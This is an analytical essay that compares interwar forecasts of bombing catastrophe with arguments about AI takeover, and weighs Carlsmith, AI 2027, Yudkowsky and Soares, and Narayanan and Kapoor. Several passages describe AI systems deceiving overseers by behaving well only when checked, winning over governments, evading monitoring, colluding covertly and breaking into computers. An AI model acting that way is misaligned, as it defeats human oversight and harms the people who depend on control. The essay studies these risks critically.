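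Carlsmith gives several reasons why warnings might not be enough. People may notice a problem without being able to solve it. Training a system not to lie may only teach it to avoid lies that its trainers can detect. More capable systems will be better at predicting what people will catch, so warnings could become rarer while the danger grows. And some developers may continue despite the warnings. He compares this with climate change, where the first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896 and the problem is still getting worse.

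Carlsmith also gives examples on the other side. Accidents led the United States and other countries to cut back on nuclear power. Fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and people have refrained from cloning humans. These are a few hand-picked cases, much like the evidence interwar writers had about morale. Douhet stopped calculating when he reached the response step, while Carlsmith assigned it a probability, which makes the uncertainty easier to see but does little to reduce it.

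### One route or many

Yudkowsky has long objected to calculations like this one, which he calls the "multiple stage fallacy". His example is a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination might fail. Silver gave Trump an even chance of surviving each stage and concluded that he had about a 2% chance overall (0.5^6 ≈ 0.016). Trump won the nomination. A candidate who had survived four stages was stronger than Silver had thought, so his chance of surviving the fifth should have been much better than even.

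The same problem could affect premise 5. If premise 4 has come true, people have already had warnings and still let AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage, so they are probably bad at responding. Carlsmith acknowledges that by then "things are looking dire", but his 40% may still be too low. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak test because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

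A separate objection is that a takeover could happen in several ways, while the calculation covers only one. Counting more routes raises the total, but by less than if they were independent, because nearly all of them require capable, misaligned systems that someone has deployed. Four independent routes, each with a 5.1% chance, would give a total of 19% (1 − 0.949^4). Suppose instead that the first three premises have a 21% chance of holding, and that each of four routes then has a one in four chance of success. The total is 14%, and adding more such routes cannot raise it above 21%.

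Carlsmith's calculation already covers many of these routes. Premise 5 concerns the combined effect of all the systems seeking power, whether they hack, trade, persuade or build weapons, so counting each method again would make the estimate too high. The calculation leaves out cases where an early premise is false but disaster happens anyway, for example because someone builds a dangerous system out of curiosity or a less sophisticated system seeks power. Carlsmith says his figure is a lower bound for this reason, and would add a percentage point or two. That addition seems small, though he also warns that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to go wrong.

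The objection works better as a defence of *AI 2027*, whose authors call it "one of many possible futures". OpenBrain has a clear lead in the story, whereas several American companies were close together at the start of 2026. The AI Futures Project responded with another scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, in which two rivals are only a month behind the leader. A mistake in the first story therefore does not show that takeover is unlikely. But each new story has its own untested steps, and writing several stories does not show that any of those steps would work.

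Survival also takes several steps. If people have to control ten successive generations of AI and have a 95% chance of controlling each, their chance of controlling all ten is only about 60% (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). This calculation can mislead for the same reason as Silver's, since people who have controlled nine generations have probably learned something that helps with the tenth.

### Countermeasures, numbers and reactions

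Interwar forecasts that considered the opponent's best reply tended to be more accurate, and Carlsmith considers it well. He expects a world with misaligned AI systems to have much better tools for detecting and restraining them, some run by other AI. He lists what a system would need to gain power, such as money, computers, factories and human workers, and what might stop it from getting them. For example, factories that make advanced chips cost billions of dollars and would be hard to build in secret.

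*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes closest to Baldwin, because its title covers every developer and every defence anyone might invent. Its chess comparison assumes that the two sides start with equal resources. A strong player with enough extra pieces can beat the best program, and people start with the factories, power stations and armies. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would see this too, and would behave well until it had caught up. That is a good reply, but the outcome then depends on whether anyone notices in time, and greater intelligence would help the system hide without guaranteeing that it succeeds.

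Those who predict AI catastrophe have a better argument about testing. Developers can learn from failures only while a system is too weak to overpower people, but they need to get a stronger system right. A safety method that works on the weak system might fail on the strong one, and nobody would get another try. British crews had a similar problem with asdic, an early form of sonar, after easy trials. This is a strong reason to doubt a safety method that has passed only easy tests, but it does not show that every method will fail.

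*AI 2027* describes countermeasures in more detail than either. OpenBrain looks inside its models for signs of plotting, gives them fake opportunities to misbehave, and agrees with the government on an emergency shutdown system for data centres. In the slowdown ending, better monitoring succeeds. The race ending therefore depends at least as much on a bad decision by a few people as on an unstoppable machine.

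The scenario's numbers are more open to challenge. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI currently speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. The *AI 2027* summary gives 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 for full superintelligence, which is more than a thousand times the current estimate. British planners extrapolated from sixteen night raids by a factor of about 1,700. The comparison is a little unfair, because *AI 2027* estimates each stage separately and allows for a shortage of computing power, so that 300,000 very fast copies of Agent-4 speed up progress only about 50 times. Still, it has no observations of speedups anywhere near that large.

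Yudkowsky and Soares generalize from a single case, human evolution, to every system developers might train. Carlsmith had already pointed out a weakness in such comparisons, which is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people control much of the process that produces an AI system. His 5% estimate could also be applied too broadly if others quote it without its range, as happened with the British casualty multiplier.

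None of the three accounts relies on mass panic. *AI 2027* instead depends on officials trusting an AI system for long enough to give it control of the military and the economy. The summary covers the people who resist in one sentence: "Some humans continue to work against it, but they are discredited." Douhet gave about as little support for his prediction that public order would collapse. The prediction that governments will adopt AI quickly is better founded. The US Defense Department signed $800 million of contracts with four AI companies in 2025, more than a year earlier than in the scenario. But the scenario also depends on an AI that can quietly win over a government and isolate the AI's critics, and covert persuasion has so far had little effect in experiments.

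Carlsmith also doubts his own argument because very specific visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong, and because most of the people he discusses AI with are friends and colleagues who were already worried about it. Both are reasons to trust his overall estimate less, though neither refutes a premise.

### Can institutions hold?

The best-known reassuring forecast is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. They expect people to have time to adapt and keep control, because a new AI method has little effect until someone turns it into a product and organisations rearrange their work around it. They give no probabilities and describe their account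 as the median outcome, which leaves room for a substantial chance of something much worse.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, keep the main claim but expect AI's abilities to continue improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but point to a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. They want resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, to become central to how society handles AI.

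The same questions apply to this view as to the alarming ones. Narayanan and Kapoor propose many countermeasures, including audits before deployment and monitoring afterwards, but they say much less about how a misaligned system would try to get around them. They argue that people will trust a system with more important work only after it has proved itself on less important work. This helps against a system that is merely unreliable, but a deceptive one would do the less important work well.

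The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes this objection with a comparison to espionage. Good passwords and spam filters are enough against ordinary criminals, but an intelligence service also has to consider whether its own staff are working for the enemy. Likewise, using AI to defend against AI will not help if the defenders are misaligned too. In the group's scenario, American and Chinese systems that are supposed to guard against each other make a deal instead. The group agrees that monitoring and similar controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, so its objection depends on its forecast that AI will soon go far beyond that level.

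Narayanan and Kapoor may also have generalized too far from their evidence of slow adoption. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals would do, in areas such as crime, insurance and child protection, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They think safety is a major reason. For instance, a tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The AI Futures Project answers that chatbots spread differently because nobody has to wait for a hospital to buy one. It cites a survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

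Those surveys count anyone who uses AI at all. Narayanan and Kapoor had already noted that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. They could therefore be right that adoption is slow across the economy as a whole, but a takeover does not require every hospital and law firm to adopt AI. In *AI 2027* the adopters that matter most are the AI companies, the government and the military, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave the military out of their analysis. Slow adoption elsewhere suggests that employment will change gradually, but it is a poor reason to dismiss takeover.

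Two of their forecasts already look doubtful. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at predicting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that events have refuted these predictions or soon will. AI's success at raising real donations counts against the prediction about persuasion, though people who give to charity may not think they are acting against their interests.

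The forecast that resilience can hold also depends on how governments react. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can skip the slow process of adoption, and they call the government's record on resilience "underwhelming". They still favor resilience because they consider the main alternative, keeping dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands, brittle. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, and a single discovery that made training cheaper could defeat the restrictions. This is a good argument for preferring resilience, but resilience could still fail.

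Their writings differ on how well preparation for catastrophic risks is going. Narayanan says in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, that society has work to do "but we're on track". The 2026 essay calls resilience the most neglected part of the defence. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that American power, water and other critical services are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. Resilience may help against dangers nobody has named, an advantage over more specific defences, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* recommends it for that reason. But people have to build it first, as Britain built its air defences, and there is little sign of that yet.

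The two sides also disagree about how to respond to an uncertain danger. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because the true risk might be zero, and they think estimates of it are too subjective to guide policy. They contrast it with nuclear war, where they think more research is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The project adds that in early March 2020 many people thought the danger of a global pandemic was too speculative to act on.

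The pandemic example has the usual selection problem, and the group mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet as a counterexample. But the group is right on its main point, that being unsure whether something is dangerous is no reason to treat it as safe. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the numbers are unreliable, as the range of Carlsmith's results shows, but people can take precautions without agreeing on a number. The AI Futures Project describes the two men as about 75% allies, since both sides want AI companies to be more open, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

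### Misuse, accident and takeover

Some of the disagreement comes from treating misuse, accidents and takeovers as one danger. In misuse, a person uses AI to do harm. In accidents and takeovers the system itself does the harm, but only in a takeover is it trying to gain power.

Misuse is the easiest to explain because some people already want to do harm. Every step of a serious cyberattack has happened many times. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have for years found software flaws better than people do, and that defenders gained a lot because they had better access to their own systems. They also recall when 15-year-olds could knock leading shopping sites offline. AI might cause another such period, with poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids suffering most. A forecast of serious damage before defences catch up is therefore well supported.

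A forecast that amateurs will soon use AI to start a deadly pandemic is weaker. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, and the models of mid-2025 gave beginners little help in the laboratory. We also know of several countermeasures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, though screening works only if companies do it. But a successful attack could kill so many people that even a low probability would justify a great deal of preparation.

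Accidents have the most evidence behind them, because agents already delete other people's files and break into the wrong computers. Much larger failures are reasonable to expect as more essential services come to depend on AI. Accidents are also easier to recover from than a takeover. Carlsmith observes that radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread or to avoid being cleaned up. The same is true of a faulty system that has no goal of preserving itself. Many copies of a system could fail in the same way at once, which would slow repairs, but it is much harder to see how such an accident could permanently disempower humanity.

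The argument for takeover is now fairly strong up to the deployment of capable systems with serious faults. Beyond that point, Carlsmith's version is the strongest because it does not depend on a particular weapon, company or year, and because he examines how people might stop a takeover. *AI 2027* is more persuasive about why leaders might keep going than about how an AI would win over a government. Yudkowsky and Soares are persuasive about the limits of testing, but their near certainty goes well beyond the evidence. Someone who gave each of the five steps a 95% chance would still put the whole chain at 77% (0.95^5 ≈ 0.77). Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a superintelligence would make all the later steps succeed together, but that relies on the same untested claim about what greater intelligence can do.

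Confidence that catastrophe is unlikely is also hard to justify. Suppose someone accepts Carlsmith's first two premises as true, keeps his figures for the third and sixth, and puts the total risk below 1%. They must then believe there is less than a 3% chance that AI systems will do a trillion dollars of damage in pursuit of power and go on to disempower humanity (0.01 / 0.38 ≈ 0.026). That figure might be right, but it would have to rest on confidence in how well people will respond, and people have not yet had to contain a capable AI system that was resisting them.

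## What acting on the forecasts cost, and where the comparison with AI fails

Governments have to decide what to do about a forecast before anyone knows whether it will come true. British ministers in the 1930s prepared for a knock-out blow that never came. Some of their preparations saved lives in the raids that did come, while others harmed people who were already ill.

### Hospitals and evacuation

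According to Airminded's *The Shadow of the Bomber* (2005), a review of Uri Bialer's book of that name, British policymakers largely shared the public's fear of air attack but disagreed about how to respond. The Air Ministry wanted a bomber force strong enough to deter Germany, while the Foreign Office at first wanted every country to disarm. About 10 million of the 12 million people who voted in the Peace Ballot, an unofficial national poll, favoured abolishing air forces. But 44 of 62 British newspapers wanted an air force as strong as any other country's.

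The emergency hospital service has the clearest link to the casualty forecasts. Britain had long had two rival hospital systems, one of charitable "voluntary" hospitals and one run by local councils. In his chapter *Preparations*, Titmuss says that the two began to work together only once the casualty estimates had become alarming and war seemed close. The rate of 72 casualties per ton implied that Britain would need 430,000 beds by the fourth week of a war. A Cabinet committee decided that the country could manage 300,000 at most and made that the target. Officials in the Ministry of Health's new hospital division doubted the Air Ministry's figures and asked whether a country with such casualties could go on fighting. They did not share these doubts with other departments. When they consulted the minister responsible for coordinating defence, he repeated the Air Ministry's latest calculations.

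Much of what the planners built was useful anyway. By October 1939, according to the Science Museum Group's *The Emergency Medical Service*, the service had access to nearly 1,000 operating theatres and had set up a national blood transfusion service. It opened special centres for burns, fractures and head injuries. In its first eight months it admitted about 82,000 sick soldiers, although planners had designed it for bombed civilians. Later surveys found that even in peacetime, Britain had lacked about a third of the hospital beds it needed.

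Acting on the forecasts harmed people who were already sick. Titmuss's chapter *Hospitals in Transition* estimates that hospitals sent home about 140,000 patients in roughly two days in September 1939. Between 7,000 and 8,000 of them had tuberculosis, and some went back to crowded homes with young children. London hospitals set aside about two-thirds of their maternity beds for casualties. One hospital social worker saw people with operable cancer go home untreated, and wrote that the nation had "inflicted such untold suffering on itself as precaution against potential suffering". When an MP raised the problem in Parliament that month, the government's spokeswoman conceded that hardships had "inevitably arisen" (Hansard, 1939). Meanwhile, the government was paying £100,000 a week for empty beds. Over the whole war, hospitals treated about 40% fewer air-raid casualties than the number of patients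 they had sent home in those two days.

The forecasts explain only part of this harm. Doctors discharged about 40,000 more patients than the ministry had expected. The Spectator (1950), reviewing Titmuss's book, blamed an old rule that soldiers come first, which people had extended without thinking to everyone injured in the war. With an accurate forecast, hospitals would have emptied fewer beds, but they could still have treated a bomb wound as more urgent than a cancer.

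The mistake also lasted well into the bombing. Planners had thought that more than 400,000 casualties might be in hospital after four weeks of raids. According to *Hospitals in Demand*, another of Titmuss's chapters, the number never exceeded 7,380 in September 1940. At least 70,000 casualty beds stood empty throughout the following winter, while waiting lists for the civilian sick grew dangerously long. Officials had good reason to keep a reserve because they still feared invasion and gas. But the government paid hospitals to keep beds empty for casualties, while the hospitals bore most of the cost of treating ordinary patients.

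Fear of bombing also drove the evacuation of the cities. According to Crane (2013), about three and a half million people moved to the countryside around the outbreak of war. Many went home when no raids came. Historians often credit the evacuation with showing officials and better-off families how badly many poor city children lived, though they disagree about how much it changed welfare policy after the war.

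### Fighters, bombers and Munich

Rowe's alarm led to radar, so fear of bombing helped Britain's air defence. But anyone who fully believed that the bomber would always get through had no reason to spend money on fighters. Britain owed its defences to people who took the danger seriously but doubted that bombers were unstoppable.

The Air Ministry's bomber force followed more directly from the forecasts, though the air force also wanted bombers to justify its independence. The bombers did not deter Germany from going to war, and in 1941 most of their crews still could not find their targets at night. By the start of 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence expected a knock-out blow in any war with Germany. The government gave the air force priority over the army, and even the army planned to spend more on anti-aircraft guns than on the force it would send to the Continent. Preparing for an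 exaggerated danger left Britain less ready for the armoured breakthrough of 1940. A larger British force might not have saved France, but it would have been more useful there than the bombers were.

In September 1938, at Munich, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia. *The Expected Consequences* quotes Churchill, who later wrote that ministers had to imagine "the most frightful scenes of ruin and slaughter in London". Bialer thinks that years of official warnings had limited what ministers felt able to do. History Today's *The Spectre of the Bomber* argues that people looking for more complicated motives have overlooked simple fear. The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued in 1961 that the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, acted on the claims of Czechoslovakia's German speakers, not on fear of air attack. Ministers also remembered the last war and knew that the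 army was weak. Since all these reasons favoured a deal, we cannot tell from the record whether ministers would have made one without the fear of bombing.

It is also hard to say whether the fear did harm at Munich. Britain used the extra year to build fighters and extend its radar chain, while Germany gained Czech weapons and factories.

British planners misjudged Germany's intentions as well as the damage a ton of bombs would do. Legro (1994) argues in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation* that the German air force was meant mainly to support the army and had neither the equipment nor the plans for an unrestricted campaign against cities. The British had worked out how many bombs Germany could drop in a day and assumed it planned to drop them on London.

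### Gas and self-defeating forecasts

A forecast can fail because people believed it and acted on it. The main interwar example is gas attack on cities. *Preparing for Poison Warfare* (Schmidt, 2017) quotes one claim that a single large gas bomb on Piccadilly Circus would kill everyone in central London, and another that 40 tons of new agents would kill every Londoner. Haldane had good reasons to think gas much less deadly than high explosive. But almost every European government used the threat to speed up civil defence, and by the outbreak of war Britain had gas masks for its whole population. No one dropped gas on a European city during the war.

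Preparation could have prevented gas attacks in two ways. Masks reduced what an attacker could gain, and stocks of gas made an attack riskier because the victim could respond in kind. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas but did not provide for inspections. Britain and France accepted it only as a promise not to use gas first. Nearly all the countries that signed it went on developing gas for attack, so in practice they relied on fear of retaliation to enforce the ban.

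The best evidence for deterrence comes from the wars in which countries did use gas. Italy used it in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not retaliate on anything like the same scale. Moral objections cannot explain why Italy and Japan used gas in one war and not in another. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on the subject, says that the Axis countries knew the Western Allies had gas. According to The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War (That Never Happenned)*, Churchill threatened in a broadcast of May 1942 to use gas on German cities if Germany used it on Soviet forces.

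Restraint had causes besides deterrence. In *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (2000), Legro points out that Germany could not yet deliver many of its newest agents when the war began. It won its early campaigns without gas and then ran short of raw materials, though fear of retaliation also influenced its armed forces. Schmidt argues that the Allies came much closer to using gas than most historians have acknowledged, and would have used it had the military situation required it. This makes the restraint look more fragile, but it also means Churchill's threat was credible.

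Mutual fear did not stop Britain and Germany from bombing each other's cities. They began the war with an understanding that they would not bomb undefended civilians, and it held for about nine months. British bombers attacked Mönchengladbach in May 1940, possibly by accident at first, and Germany did not retaliate at once. On 24 August twelve German bombers missed their targets and hit London, killing four people. Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and about 100 bombers set out for Berlin. Legro thinks the governments reacted differently partly because the British air force believed in bombing an enemy's homeland and the German one did not. Gas differed from bombing in that no air force had used it as an argument for becoming independent.

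Expecting city bombing therefore helped to bring it about, because it encouraged Britain to build a force that was good for little else. Something similar may have happened with AI. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a sceptical 2026 essay in Palladium, Ben Landau-Taylor says that Yudkowsky's predictions inspired Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei to found AI companies. If so, warnings about superintelligence have helped to speed up its development, even if they have also helped safety research.

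Anyone whose alarming forecast fails can claim that the warning worked. We can check this by looking at places where people did not prepare. For gas, the comparison with Ethiopia and China supports the claim that preparation helped, but not the prediction that 40 tons of gas could kill everyone in London.

### Douhet and the Singularity

Brett Holman compared Douhet with believers in the Singularity in a short 2013 post on Airminded, *Douhet and the Singularity*. He borrowed the historian Thomas Hippler's description of Douhet's thinking as "ahistorical historicism". Douhet held that the next war would be nothing like earlier ones, but his only evidence came from the war that had just ended. In 1937 another writer, Frank Morison, filled three-quarters of a book with the raids of the First World War and then argued that they gave only a hint of what was coming. He calculated that bombers sighted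 at Beachy Head, on the south coast, would be over central London 13 minutes later, but within a couple of years a radar station there could detect aircraft before they reached the coast.

Holman argues that believers in the Singularity, such as Ray Kurzweil, make the same mistake. They extrapolate past trends in processor speed and life expectancy to a future of uploaded minds and immortality that they say will be unlike anything in the past. He concludes that, if the past is any guide, they are "just as likely to be right" as the air-power prophets.

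The comparison identifies a real danger, which is that someone who says history no longer applies can ignore whatever looks unfavourable in it and still use the rest. But Kurzweil's prediction of immortality is a poor substitute for the argument about AI takeover, which requires neither uploaded minds nor a Singularity.

A bigger problem is that people who turned out to be right reasoned the same way. Fuller also expected the next war to look very different from the last, and he based his forecast of armoured breakthrough on what he had seen in 1917 and 1918. Douhet was wrong about air defence and civilian morale, but a reader could not have known to doubt those steps from the general form of his argument. The parallel is also easy to apply to other technologies. The Berggruen Institute's *To understand the future of cyber power* uses the same history to discuss cyber attacks.

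### Scoring a forecast of extinction

People could check Douhet's forecast in 1945 because they had survived the war, but nobody would be left to check a correct forecast of human extinction. If 100 planets each developed a technology with a 50% chance of killing everyone there, historians on the 50 or so that survived could truthfully write that every prediction of extinction on their planet had failed, just as they could if the chance had been 1%.

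This difference weakens a popular reassuring argument. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the population bomb, peak oil and other catastrophes that never came, and says that people who warn that AI threats are existential are wrong. But anyone alive to check would find that every past forecast of extinction had failed, however great the danger had been.

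Survival is still some evidence of safety. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a man who faces a firing squad and finds himself alive after every marksman has fired. He could not have observed his own death, but he has good reason to suspect they meant to miss. In the same way, a person is more likely to be alive today if the dangers of the past century were small. Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning goes.

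Most of the alarms on such lists did not predict extinction. People could have survived a mass famine or an oil shortage, so survivorship bias does not explain why forecasts of those events turned out wrong. Some entries may not have been false alarms. CSIS includes a pundit's 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, and responds that Covid-19 killed 7 million. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, which is much closer to the warning.

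Such lists also leave out missed alarms. The blog Astral Codex Ten points out that people worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol, which killed or poisoned a great many people. It also questions whether anyone has shown that false alarms are more common than missed ones.

Vague forecasts are hard to score even when people survive. In his 1932 speech, Baldwin also predicted that the next war would wipe out "European civilisation". The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, which Landau-Taylor compares to the toll of the Thirty Years' War, fought with pikes and muskets. He says many who had predicted doom still felt vindicated. Airminded's *The end of the world as we know it* considers whether interwar writers who predicted the end of civilisation meant only something like the Second World War. Holman doubts it, because those who went into detail usually described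 air attack.

### Adaptation and early evidence

The people who sent the bombers found ways around radar and searchlights. A capable AI system could find its own ways around defences, perhaps in minutes, and could study those defences while helping to build them. This is a reason to worry more about AI than the history of air defence suggests, because British engineers had years to respond to each German improvement.

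AI developers can retrain the system they are worried about, an advantage Fighter Command lacked. In Anthropic's simulated break-ins, newer Claude models did severe harm much less often than Mythos 5. This makes today's systems look more controllable than an enemy air force. The advantage would disappear if a system learned to behave well only when someone was checking.

People are also learning about AI while they use it. The British planners had sixteen night raids to work from, whereas more than a billion people now use AI and developers can run the same test thousands of times. This should make forecasts in both directions easier to correct. *Humanity in the Age of AI* argued in December 2025 that nobody had observed the things that catastrophe would require, including sustained self-improvement, independent strategic awareness and lethal misalignment that people could not correct. Nobody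 has yet observed such lethal misalignment. But within a year AI agents had cooperated covertly and broken into other companies' computers, and AI was speeding up AI research. These developments seriously weaken the paper's claim that current systems lacked the properties that would make catastrophe plausible.

Early evidence from AI systems is mostly reassuring, because people can fix faults before the stakes become very high. But it comes from systems that people can still overpower, and widespread use makes the evidence harder to act on. British businesses did not depend on German bombers in 1938, but hospitals, banks and armies may depend on an AI system by the time it looks dangerous.

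### Douhet and the atomic bomb

The atomic bomb made Douhet's level of destruction possible, though it did not make his forecast correct. The Hiroshima bomb burned out about 4.4 square miles, equal to 58 of his 500-metre circles. He had expected 500 bombers to destroy 50 circles in a day. Four years of heavy bombing had refuted his arithmetic, but anyone who concluded from this in July 1945 that such destruction was impossible would have been proved wrong within weeks.

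The bomb did less for the rest of his forecast, since Japan surrendered without a popular revolt.

This history is a reason not to relax completely when a dated forecast of AI catastrophe fails, because a new training method could supply an ability that today's systems lack. Landau-Taylor observes that people tend to lose interest in a predicted apocalypse after 20 or 30 years, and Hiroshima came 24 years after *The Command of the Air*. But a forecast can never fail if any future invention can rescue it. It is better to treat the revised version as a new forecast that needs its own evidence and date. In 1939 that evidence would have been the discovery of nuclear fission, and Douhet's book would have added nothing to it.

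### Preparing for a danger of uncertain size

A precaution is worth taking if the harm it is expected to prevent is greater than its cost. This is true when *p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, where *p* is the chance that the forecast is right, *r* is the share of the harm that the precaution would prevent, *L* is the harm without preparation, and *C* is the cost of the precaution.

Suppose that sending home 140,000 patients in 1939 killed one in a hundred of them, or 1,400 people, and that if 400,000 casualties had arrived, the empty beds would have saved one in ten, or 40,000 people. Both rates are invented. On these figures, clearing the beds was worthwhile if the forecast had more than a 3.5% chance of being right (1,400 / 40,000), so a minister could reasonably have given the order even if he thought the Air Staff were almost certainly wrong.

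But the minister could have emptied only some of the 140,000 beds. The first 20,000 would have been useful in almost any air war, even though nobody knew which cities Germany would bomb. The last 20,000 would have helped only if casualties came close to the number forecast, and clearing them harmed about as many sick people as clearing the first. When a forecast is probably right about the kind of danger but wrong about its size, each increase in precautions needs its own justification.

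Hospitals could also have waited to empty their beds, since doing so took only about two days. But planners feared that an opening attack could overwhelm the hospitals before the beds were ready. The decision therefore depended on how fast the attack would come, which was the part of the forecast that planners got most wrong.

Concentrating on one danger can also leave people exposed to another. Officials stockpiled burial forms but were unprepared for people who survived the raids but lost their homes. Rest centres, blankets and repair crews would have helped in a light attack as well as a heavy one.

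For AI, independent testing, incident reports and rehearsed shutdowns are like the first 20,000 beds, because they help with ordinary accidents and would be worth having even if takeover were impossible. Stopping work on more capable systems would be a much greater sacrifice, because people would lose whatever good those systems might have done. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI* takes seriously the warning that fear-driven regulation could do more harm than good, although the investor Peter Thiel, an early source of that warning, has money in AI companies. People who missed out on a treatment because of an AI rule would be even harder to count than the patients hospitals sent home in 1939.

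The case for expensive precautions is stronger when waiting would remove the chance to act. The Ministry of Health could refill its hospitals within months, but nobody could reverse a successful AI takeover. The size of the possible loss is still not enough to decide what to do. In the late 1950s American analysts feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union had only four in place. Someone who fears extinction can use the same enormous *L* to argue for a pause in AI development or for a race to build a safe system first. Choosing between them requires estimating how much each would reduce or increase the danger.
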